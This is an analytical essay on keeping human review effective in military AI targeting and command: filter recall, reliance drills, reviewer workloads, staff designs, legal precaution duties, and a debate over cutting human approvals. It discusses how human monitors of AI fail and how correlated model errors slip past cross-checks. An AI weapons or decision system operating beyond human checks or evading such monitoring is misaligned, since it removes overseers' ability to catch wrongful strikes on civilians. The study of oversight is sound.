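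The researchers, several of them cadets, used an Army simulation program in which computer-controlled forces fight each other. A battalion cleared a village 30 times without an AI advantage and 30 times with one. To represent the advantage, they gave the battalion current information about the enemy, an added reconnaissance task and extra support from another company, and raised its speed from 4.15 kilometres an hour to as much as 88.99. The result shows how a better-informed and much faster battalion performs, but the researchers assumed that a decision aid would produce those improvements.

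Even then, the median sensor-to-shooter time fell by only about 8 seconds, from 2.99 minutes to 2.86. The mean probably fell mainly because the slowest cases got faster, since the slow end of the range dropped from 38 minutes to 21.8.

The results don't include accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues list shots and hits among the data they collected, but they left both out of the published table, and a count of hits would include hits on the wrong targets. Average friendly losses and average enemy killed both fell slightly, from 238 to 233 and from 112 to 106. The researchers mainly wanted to demonstrate an assessment method, and they acknowledge that the program made it very hard to include a real algorithm. Their paper is a reasonable first attempt at such a method but very weak evidence that filtering works.

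The measures Matei and Reed propose have a similar gap. They cover how much data arrives, how long software takes to process it, how quickly a decision follows and how far users trust the output. Matei and Reed would estimate trust partly from how often staff adopt the recommendations, so an officer who approved everything without looking would get a perfect score on that part. An army that adopts these measures should also track the catch rate.

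### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, warns about AI systems that determine which options reach a commander at all. This triage trap differs from automation bias, in which the commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one target. Training people to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but it cannot help them question options they have never seen.

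Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. When a participant left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, the system gave that feed a low priority. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised their uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof, but it suggests that a filter is safer if it ranks material without deleting it, because the analyst needed the saved footage to correct the error.

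Talbert mainly proposes that doctrine specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer. This would bring back some of the work that filtering removed. If an officer gets 20 target nominations an hour and spends two minutes on each, they take 40 minutes. Adding two alternatives to each nomination, at 30 seconds per alternative, raises that to 60 minutes and leaves no time for a surge. Talbert sensibly wants to reserve this requirement for decisions with irreversible consequences, and would relax it for missile defence.

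### Why a share of bytes is misleading

According to a 2026 white paper in NATO's lessons-learned portal, a commander may see 0.006 percent of drone data, or about five seconds from a day of video. This figure doesn't show how much relevant information the commander misses, because it measures bytes. An hour of video might fill 900 megabytes, while a line of text giving the position and heading of three tanks takes about 60 bytes. If the tanks are all that matters in that hour, a commander who reads the line misses nothing relevant, despite receiving less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the data. A commander who watches half the footage could still miss the four seconds in which children get out of a car.

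A better measure is recall, the share of relevant items that the filter passes on. If a thousand hours of video contain 20 events that would change the commander's decision and the filter passes on 18, its recall is 90 percent, regardless of how much video it removes.

To measure a filter's recall, analysts have to check clips it rejected. Suppose it rejects 12,000 clips in a week, and analysts check 300 of them at random and find nothing relevant. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. The analysts can then be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the rejected clips, or 120, were relevant. Neither Matei and Reed nor Talbert gives such a figure for any military filter.

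It is hard to know how much a filter helps without a baseline. A filter that removes half the reports saves a mediator no more time than skipping every second one, so it is an improvement only if the reports it drops are less important than those chance would drop. Some filters also leave a lot to review. The Cipher Brief notes that Ukrainian officials describe Avengers as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement, but asks when validation by exhausted analysts stops being real.

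### Three staff designs

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three versions of a smaller staff that works with AI agents. In one, the Networked Staff, each section keeps some people and gets its own agent. The intelligence agent sends its account of likely enemy moves directly to the agent for artillery and missiles, which starts looking for areas to target. People review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander.

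Giving each staff function its own node spreads the load by subject, so intelligence officers still judge intelligence. But a mistake about the enemy may shape the fire plan before anyone reviews it. Jensen and Strohmeyer list seven functions, each with its own node, so 21 pairs of nodes could contradict each other. They warn that, without structure, officers "risk drowning in insights".

The Relational Staff concentrates the load on the switcher, who chooses between the plans of competing agent clusters. Jensen and Strohmeyer call this role "a tremendous amount to ask any staff officer". A headquarters could use several switchers, but they would have to negotiate with one another, which would slow the flow of information.

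In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of people works through a planning agent. Operations agents adjust its plans for readiness, supplies and the enemy's likely approach, and the results feed into the next version. The staff follow one developing plan instead of comparing several finished ones, so they may have less switching to do. But somebody still has to notice if the agents move the artillery to save fuel and leave a road uncovered. If the agents revise the plan every few minutes, the person tracking those changes could end up doing the same kind of switching.

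Jensen and Strohmeyer found that the Adaptive Staff scored highest of three concepts, but the scores came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models assessed how each concept would handle a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing, and their answers tended to assume that the AI analysis would work. Their agreement is weak evidence, since different AI models often make the same mistakes. No one measured the workload of people using any of the concepts. Military Strategy Magazine questions two premises behind such proposals, namely that language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning, and that staffs built only on them can handle the art of war as well as its science.

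### A specialist AI operator

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose that a specialist supervise the AI. They compare this AI operator to a mahout, who steers an elephant while soldiers fight from a tower on its back. The operator runs several models at once, watches for odd behaviour and chooses the best one for the conditions. If none is reliable, the operator turns the AI off or switches to a simpler system that follows fixed rules. The commander receives output that the operator has already vetted.

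Feldman and colleagues mainly have autonomous weapons in mind, but the idea could also apply to an AI decision-support system. A model trained on summer footage could be swapped for another after snowfall, and the commander wouldn't need to know how either one works. Using models with different designs or training data also makes it less likely that one enemy trick will fool them all.

The operator would certainly be a switcher, because the job is to move control between systems. Whether that adds to the overload depends on how much the operator has to examine. Suppose two models each label 1,000 objects as military or civilian, each gets 100 wrong, and the operator examines the objects on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on about 180 objects and are both wrong on about 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, similar to what researchers found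 for AI models judging synthetic images, they disagree on only 54 and are both wrong on 73. The operator then has far fewer objects to examine, but comparing the labels misses 73 of each model's 100 errors.

Feldman and colleagues also want displays that show a model's internal responses. These might reveal when a model is processing unfamiliar images unreliably, but they may show nothing wrong when it correctly processes an outdated database entry. The commander would depend on the operator to recognise problems that the commander no longer sees, so it is important not to assume that vetted information is correct.

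The paper proposes a concept but does not test it. The 1993 flight simulation indirectly supports one part of it, because people were very good at detecting the software's failures when monitoring was their only task. That result favours a full-time AI operator, as long as that person has no other tasks, such as answering the radio.

### Experiments with AI-assisted staffs

Armed forces have begun testing AI-assisted staffs, but the published results are mostly about speed. Matei and Reed report that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite imagery for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. According to the headline of a 2025 news report they cite, an AI model sped up a battle staff's decisions "seven-fold" in an Air Force experiment. They also write that a new command system improved communication speed, tempo and the quality of decisions at an Army exercise the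 same year, but they give no figures.

Saving 12 hours of image processing relieves whoever used to do it, but it could add to the workload of the next person in the chain, because recommendations that once arrived twice a day can now arrive every few minutes. To know whether the staff as a whole is less overloaded, experimenters would have to record how long reports wait at each desk and how many errors get past it.

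### Reliance drills

A reliance drill tests whether operators can work with an AI system without depending on it too much. Examiners plant known errors among the system's outputs and directly measure the catch rate, which is the share of those errors the operator rejects. They also record how many correct outputs the operator rejects by mistake.

A drill must be long to measure an operator's catch rate precisely. An operator who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80 percent, but the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between 71 and 87 percent. If examiners keep errors at a realistic 1 percent of outputs, 20 errors require 2,000 outputs, or about 67 hours of reviewing at two minutes each. Planting errors in 10 percent of outputs cuts that to less than seven hours, but people find frequent errors more easily, so the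 score would probably be too high.

One compromise is to spread the errors over several weeks of exercises. Another is to test ten analysts on 200 outputs each. The commander would then learn roughly how well the unit performs, but not which analysts need help.

Drills with planted errors almost by definition measure how well operators catch errors, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. Evidence that they also train operators is mixed. In the flight simulation, people caught more failures when the software's reliability varied, and planted errors might have a similar effect. But simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and frequent feedback can make people more reluctant to report rare errors. Examiners also have to anticipate how the system will fail. If they plant only mislabelled vehicles, operators may become good at spotting those and still accept an old database entry.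 Drills are safer in exercises than in live work, where staff might dismiss a real anomaly as part of the test and someone would have to remove every planted target before anybody acted on it.

INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a proposal published by the US National Defense University, calls for training in both technical fluency and cognitive discipline. It also matches the form of human engagement to the system's level of autonomy, and drills could do the same. Examiners would plant bad recommendations in software that recommends, and stage situations in which the operator ought to step in for software that acts by itself.

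### Limits on cases per reviewer

A commander can also limit how many reports each person reviews. If a review takes two minutes and reviewers should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the limit is 21 reports an hour for each reviewer, so 40 reports an hour would require two reviewers.

How the two reviewers divide the work affects how long reports take. If each receives 20 reports an hour in a separate queue, the queue model gives a mean of 6 minutes from arrival to completion. If they share a single queue and whoever is free takes the next report, the mean falls to 3.6 minutes, although neither works faster. Separate queues are slower because one reviewer can be idle while the other has five reports waiting. Sharing works only if both can handle any report, so it suits routine checks of vehicles better than questions about enemy intentions.

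The limit protects the quality of reviews only if the commander accepts that some targets have to wait when no more reviewers are available. Even so, careful review may need fewer people than commanders fear. At the Iran war's average of 342 targets a day, five minutes per target would require four reviewers on twelve-hour shifts, each busy 70 percent of the time. Four hours per target would require 163, far fewer than the more than 2,000 people who contributed to the Iraq-era targeting cell that CSET compared with Maven. The real number would be higher, because reviewers also have to look at the candidates they reject.

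### Independent second checks

A second reviewer helps most when working independently, because two people who rely on the same database can miss the same error. Talbert suggests that, where there are enough people, the person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. Small units could use a brief pause or a second check instead.

Talbert would also hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, because seeing a number such as 94 percent can anchor it. This seems worth trying, though a busy analyst might use the score to decide which cases deserve more time. A stricter version would hide the AI's whole answer at first, as the aircraft experiments did. A good reason to keep first opinions separate is the medical trial in which a model largely repeated doctors' diagnoses after seeing them.

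Talbert also makes two less demanding suggestions: questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why the target currently meets the criteria. Writing the sentence takes perhaps 15 seconds, but Talbert admits that such measures can turn into ritual. An officer could paste the same sentence 40 times, or have an AI write 40 different ones, without considering whether each target meets the criteria.

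Checking every report twice doubles the reviewing, so an overloaded headquarters can't do it. It could reserve second checks for cases such as strikes near homes or targets whose latest image is more than a year old.

### Adaptive automation and manual fallback

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person's workload rises and returns them when it falls. The system needs a way to estimate workload, such as counting the reports waiting, timing the person's responses or taking the submarine measurements that Conklin and colleagues propose but have not tested.

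Which tasks the software takes over matters more than how it measures workload. The switcher who gets 24 reports an hour spends 20 seconds on each finding the right material. Software that found it first would cut the mean time to completion from 35 minutes to 10 and leave the judgement to the switcher. If the software started approving targets instead, no person would be checking them at the busiest moment. Even harmless changes could leave people unsure which tasks are theirs at a given moment, so the display has to make that clear.

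Every headquarters that uses AI needs a plan for working without it. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can take control when networks degrade, and they recommend an "AI facilitator" qualification for mid-grade officers. But 20 people can't do by hand the work that used to take 2,000. If output depended only on headcount, they could handle about 1 percent of the targets. A realistic fallback plan lists which tasks to drop, and staff need to practise the remaining tasks often enough to stay good at them.

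Switching to a rule-based system, as Feldman and colleagues suggest, would allow more of the work to continue. Such a system is more predictable than a neural network but not necessarily more accurate. In 2003, the rule-based Patriot system misclassified a British jet as a missile.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they would reduce overload or the errors it causes. None of the measured effects comes from a real targeting cell.

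| Remedy | Measured effects | Still a proposal or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases or tasks per person | Less delay at lower utilisation; better monitoring when it is the only task | The right limit for reviewing targets |
| Independent second checks | People and models often err on different images; seeing an earlier answer reduces independence | The gain in catch rate for military staff |
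| Reliance drills | Variable reliability improved detection in a flight simulation | Whether planted errors improve later performance in combat |
| Filtering | Large time savings on some tasks | Recall, and fewer errors by the people who use the output |
| Adaptive automation | Workload estimates for one person supervising a swarm | Better human checks as a result |
| Manual fallback | None for AI-assisted staffs | How much work a small staff could continue |
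| Specialist AI operators | None for the role itself | Better choice of models and less load on commanders |
| New staff designs | None on people | Less overload and better plans |

A remedy that ranks low in the table can still be worthwhile. A headquarters needs a manual fallback whether or not anyone has run an experiment on it, because networks fail. Filtering is also unavoidable at current data volumes, so the choice is which filter to use and how often to check what it rejects.

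Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* recommends that every major US wargame that uses AI compare staffs with and without AI agents. Scale AI sells this kind of software, but the suggestion is good. Such a comparison could also test most of the remedies in the table. Staffs of equal size and experience would face the same scenario, with the same hidden decoys and outdated entries. Observers would record how long each staff took and count its wrong approvals, wrong rejections and missed targets. They would also raise the number of reports until each staff began to fail.

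## Would fewer human approvals make military AI safer?

Most of these remedies keep a person approving what the AI proposes and give that person more time, help or practice. Some critics think it is a mistake to rely on that approval. They would either let well-tested machines make certain decisions or have people set the machine's goals and limits before the fighting starts. Humanitarian organisations and many lawyers reply that a person must still judge whether an attack is lawful.

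### Letting tested machines decide

Hill and Gerras doubt the usual argument for pairing people with AI, which is that the pair will perform better than either alone because each has abilities the other lacks. They argue that good decisions also depend on the conditions in which people make them. Reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues give them some support, since pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the machine alone.

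One objection to requiring human approval is that it causes delays. Suppose two drones are meant to jam a radar just before eight others attack it. If approval for the jammers comes 40 seconds late, the eight arrive while the radar is still working. In a force with many unmanned sensors and weapons, one late approval can leave every later decision a little more out of date.

Supporters of fewer approvals also argue that requiring many can give false assurance. An army whose overloaded staff approve actions in batches may still tell the public that a person is in the loop, when it is using something close to an autonomous weapon and hasn't tested it as one.

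In a later essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that machines that make lethal decisions must "be better than the best" human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles. They accept that finding out whether machines can meet this standard may take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars. No army is known to hold its human reviewers to anything like it.

They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only for decision support. As partial evidence, they cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. A hiring experiment is weak evidence about air strikes, but it raises a fair question about whether reviewers also see the people on a machine's list as less human.

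Their argument about rivals has less to do with safety. They expect Russia and China to build such systems because their working-age populations are shrinking and because machines don't stage coups. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall may be right, but a faster weapon could prevent defeat in battle while killing more of the wrong people. He also accepted that people could supervise the AI.

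### Keeping a person responsible for each attack

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision. For example, software can estimate how many people are in a building, but a person must still judge whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

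The ICRC also argues on practical grounds that armies deceive each other and keep changing tactics, so the data used to build a model can stop being representative soon after a war begins. A person might notice that the lorries in a supposed supply convoy are carrying mattresses and goats, and guess that families are fleeing, but a model with no category for fleeing families can't classify the convoy that way.

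Tests may not reveal such gaps in advance. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture of how AI fails, and that data from one war may apply poorly to another. This is a serious problem for Hill and Gerras's proposal, which depends on tests. But it also affects human reviewers, who can't know when to doubt a system if nobody knows where it fails.

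The ICRC and Human Rights Watch differ on how much to restrict military AI. The ICRC thinks AI decision-support systems could help protect civilians, for instance by warning forces that civilians are present. It would also allow some autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a limited time, over a limited area and in limited numbers. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Its conditions for lifting the moratorium include keeping speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities.

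Accountability is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because a person can be held responsible for a strike that nobody checked. At Minab, a person approved the strike. Still, unlike a machine, reviewers who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to object.

Governments haven't settled this question even for autonomous weapons. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 128 countries will keep negotiating until 2028 after Russia blocked formal treaty talks. The United States also opposed stronger terms, and the agreement to keep talking leaves open whether any future rules will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

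### What the law asks of a rushed reviewer

The main legal rule on checking targets, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out that Article 57's wording implies that a human makes the decision.

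"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military needs. In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, and one of these is the time a reviewer takes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. Reviewers catch 10 of them if they spend 20 seconds on each nomination, and 60 if they spend five minutes. The longer reviews take about 78 more hours and stop 50 more wrong strikes, or one for every hour and a half of extra review. That seems a small amount of time to prevent a wrong strike. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong and the catch rates stay the same, preventing each additional wrong strike takes nearly 16 hours. A commander might still have to spend that time for strikes on homes, but the case is less clear for strikes on isolated radar sites.

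The law sets no minimum review time. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a launcher is firing, while five minutes may be too short to learn who lives in a house. But commanders can't sensibly weigh benefits against drawbacks without some idea of how often the system is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors. Wolf's list of possible precautions for choosing the features that software uses to identify targets begins with measuring how often the system nominates the wrong target.

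Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse missed precautions by citing time pressure it created. A commander who sets a tight deadline could usually extend it, add reviewers or accept fewer targets. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, similarly warns that the pace at which AI suggests targets may not satisfy the duty to take every feasible precaution.

Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could put civilians at risk, from choosing the method and the features for classifying targets to confirming that the aircraft has found the right building. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. A reviewer at the end of the process may have no practical way to catch such an error, but the people who planned the attack might. Article 57 therefore supports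 last-minute approval less than defenders of that approval sometimes suggest, though it does not support dropping the approval if a careful review is feasible and would save civilians.

### Moving judgement earlier

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University have proposed moving more human judgement to an earlier stage, though their position changed within a few weeks. In the first of their two "Losing the Loop" essays, which INSS published in April 2026, they treat this move as a danger. They write that as AI filters and ranks information, human authority moves into design, programming and authorisation. It also spreads across designers, commanders and operators, so it is harder to say who is responsible. They add that a system may infer a strike's effects from the same data that prompted the strike, and so confirm its own assumptions.

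Their second essay describes five levels of autonomy and matches each to a form of human involvement. At the lowest level, people interpret and validate every output. At the middle level, software carries out limited tasks and people review it at fixed points. At the highest, control comes mainly from testing before deployment and from limits in doctrine. The essay also introduces Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), a command model that combines human and machine abilities. INSS describes SYNTHComm as including auditable logs and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds.

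The version in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May opinion article in Breaking Defense, relies much more on software. In it, Annett and Giordano argue that final approval comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets, and that approving every earlier step would be too slow. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

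They describe this with three functions of frequency, f. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, and high frequencies for quick reactions. A(f) is the system's own behaviour, W(f) is the weighting people impose, and applying W to A gives S(f), what the system actually does. A ban on striking near hospitals would be low-frequency, and W would preserve it throughout the campaign. A drone's swerve around a new radar would be high-frequency, and W could strengthen or weaken it depending on the risk.

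An audio equaliser works in much the same way, but engineers can measure the frequency of a sound. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to strike a building, and they report no tests, so for now the mathematics is mostly an analogy. The May article also doesn't mention the April version's mandatory checkpoints, which matter because they would still require skilled reviewers on duty.

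In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. They contrast it with meaningful human control, in which an operator oversees a system directly and has the time and information to intervene. They argue that constant oversight wastes much of the benefit of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Devitt's earlier version of the idea (2023), in which people specify beforehand what a weapon may do in various situations, was closer to a patient's advance care directive.

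Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional ground robot that must take a wounded soldier to surgery. The robot offers three routes. The commander chooses one and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour will add more than 5 percent to the journey, the robot must notify the commander and make a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour in an area with no radio signal, so the robot goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour only once the message gets through.

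The story makes a good case for delegation, since waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But a commander can approve a detour while it is under way, whereas approval comes too late once a missile has hit. The robot was also saving someone, which makes this an easy test of an idea that Hepworth and colleagues want to apply to all military AI. The commander still had to compare routes, adjust settings and read updates during a battle, and would be a switcher if there were ten such robots.

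### Four situations

Missile defence is the best case for removing approvals. If eight missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to assess each, the operator has 80 seconds of work and will be too late for at least two. The enemy sets the deadline, so the objection to self-imposed haste doesn't apply. A missile is also military by nature, which meets one of the ICRC's conditions.

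There may still be airliners and friendly aircraft in the sky, though. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had approved the engagement, so requiring their approval didn't prevent the mistake, but a fully automatic battery with the same software would presumably have fired too. The safety of an automatic defence depends on the judgements people make beforehand, and engineers might have saved the jet by limiting the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq could have had.

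The argument from machine speed is much weaker for a planned strike. Hill and Gerras say that people working with AI will probably do well in some settings, and they direct their criticism at high-intensity war. The Minab strike was part of an intense campaign, but staff had weeks to check the target list. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns against separating human error from the AI systems used in targeting, because those systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

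A limit set in advance could have helped there. Software could block any target that nobody had compared with a recent image, no matter how tired the reviewer was. Someone would still have to look at the image, and commanders in a hurry might override the block. For planned strikes, it is probably best to use both a limit set in advance and an informed approval, since there is usually time for both.

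The case for removing the human check is weakest when there are days to spare before an intelligence report is needed. Comparing the Chinese ship's manifest with the chatbot's account might have taken an hour. A limit set in advance, such as requiring a source for each claim, could make that check easier, but someone would still have to judge whether the source supported the claim.

A nuclear warning leaves very little time, as missile defence does, but a wrong decision to fire could kill millions. It would also be hard to test whether a machine was *better than the best* at this decision. If it correctly dismissed 3,000 simulated false alarms in a row, its testers could be about 95 percent confident that it would act on fewer than one in a thousand, which is far too weak an assurance when acting on one could start a nuclear war. No one has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so simulated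 attacks would reflect their designers' guesses, much as Petrov's judgement reflected his. Hill and Gerras write about battlefield weapons and don't propose handing this decision to a machine. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) lists the displacement of human judgement among four complications of using AI in decisions to wage war.

Keeping a person in charge of a nuclear decision is therefore safer, but still risky, despite Petrov's success. Decisions made in advance can help most by giving that person more time. In peacetime, a government can decide never to launch on evidence from only one kind of sensor. It can also keep forces that would survive a first strike, so that its leader does not have to decide immediately.

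### Does this remove the need for skilled people?

If designers and planners make more of the judgements in advance, operators are less overloaded, but competence matters more. Designers and planners can work without a queue of alerts, consult lawyers and use old cases to test the limits they set for the system. But they have to foresee situations that an operator would only have to recognise, such as a school behind a new wall.

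Designers' mistakes also spread further than operators' mistakes. Suppose 20 reviewers each see 50 wrong target nominations and catch 80 percent, so 200 get through. If one reviewer's catch rate falls to 30 percent, the total rises to 225. If a software limit replaces all 20 reviewers and stops only 30 percent of the wrong nominations, 700 get through. A limit that stops 95 percent would let through 50, so good design could save many lives. An army that relies on a few designers should test their work at least as strictly as it tests its operators.

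Operators would still be necessary with fewer approvals. Hepworth and colleagues expect commanders to need realistic training with the machines, and designers to work closely with military users. Someone also has to notice when the software's limits no longer fit conditions in the war. If snow, decoys or a new front forces planners to revise those limits every day, those planners could be as hurried as the reviewers they replaced.

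### A fair comparison

Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other. A fair trial would give the same cases to a machine acting alone, one that needs a person's approval for every proposal, and one working within limits that people set beforehand. It would test the third both with and without human checkpoints, since Annett and Giordano's two versions differ on that. Wolf's legal test requires a similar comparison, because an army choosing between methods needs to know how many civilians each would mistake for targets. He sees no intrinsic reason for an AI-assisted method to do worse than a purely human one.

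Observers would count errors, time each decision and vary the pace, as in the proposed comparison of staffs with and without AI agents. They would also count hours of work, including the designers' hours, or the results would understate the work that early judgement takes. A separate team should write the cases and include lost radio links and situations the machine was not built for. Several design teams should set the limits, because a single team's result might reflect only that team's skill.

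A study comparing approval arrangements would have to be large. If one arrangement made the wrong decision in 2 percent of cases and another in 3 percent, researchers would need roughly 3,800 cases per arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing every arrangement on the same cases could reduce that number. At two minutes a case, 3,800 reviews would take about 127 hours, which is feasible for an army that plans to use the system in war.

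Hill and Gerras would have a strong case for cutting human approvals if the machine made fewer serious errors without them, including in unfamiliar situations. But if people mainly caught errors that neither the machine nor its limits stopped, removing those people would be reckless, even if they slowed everything down. The answer could well differ between missile defence and planned strikes, so an army shouldn't apply a result from one to the other.
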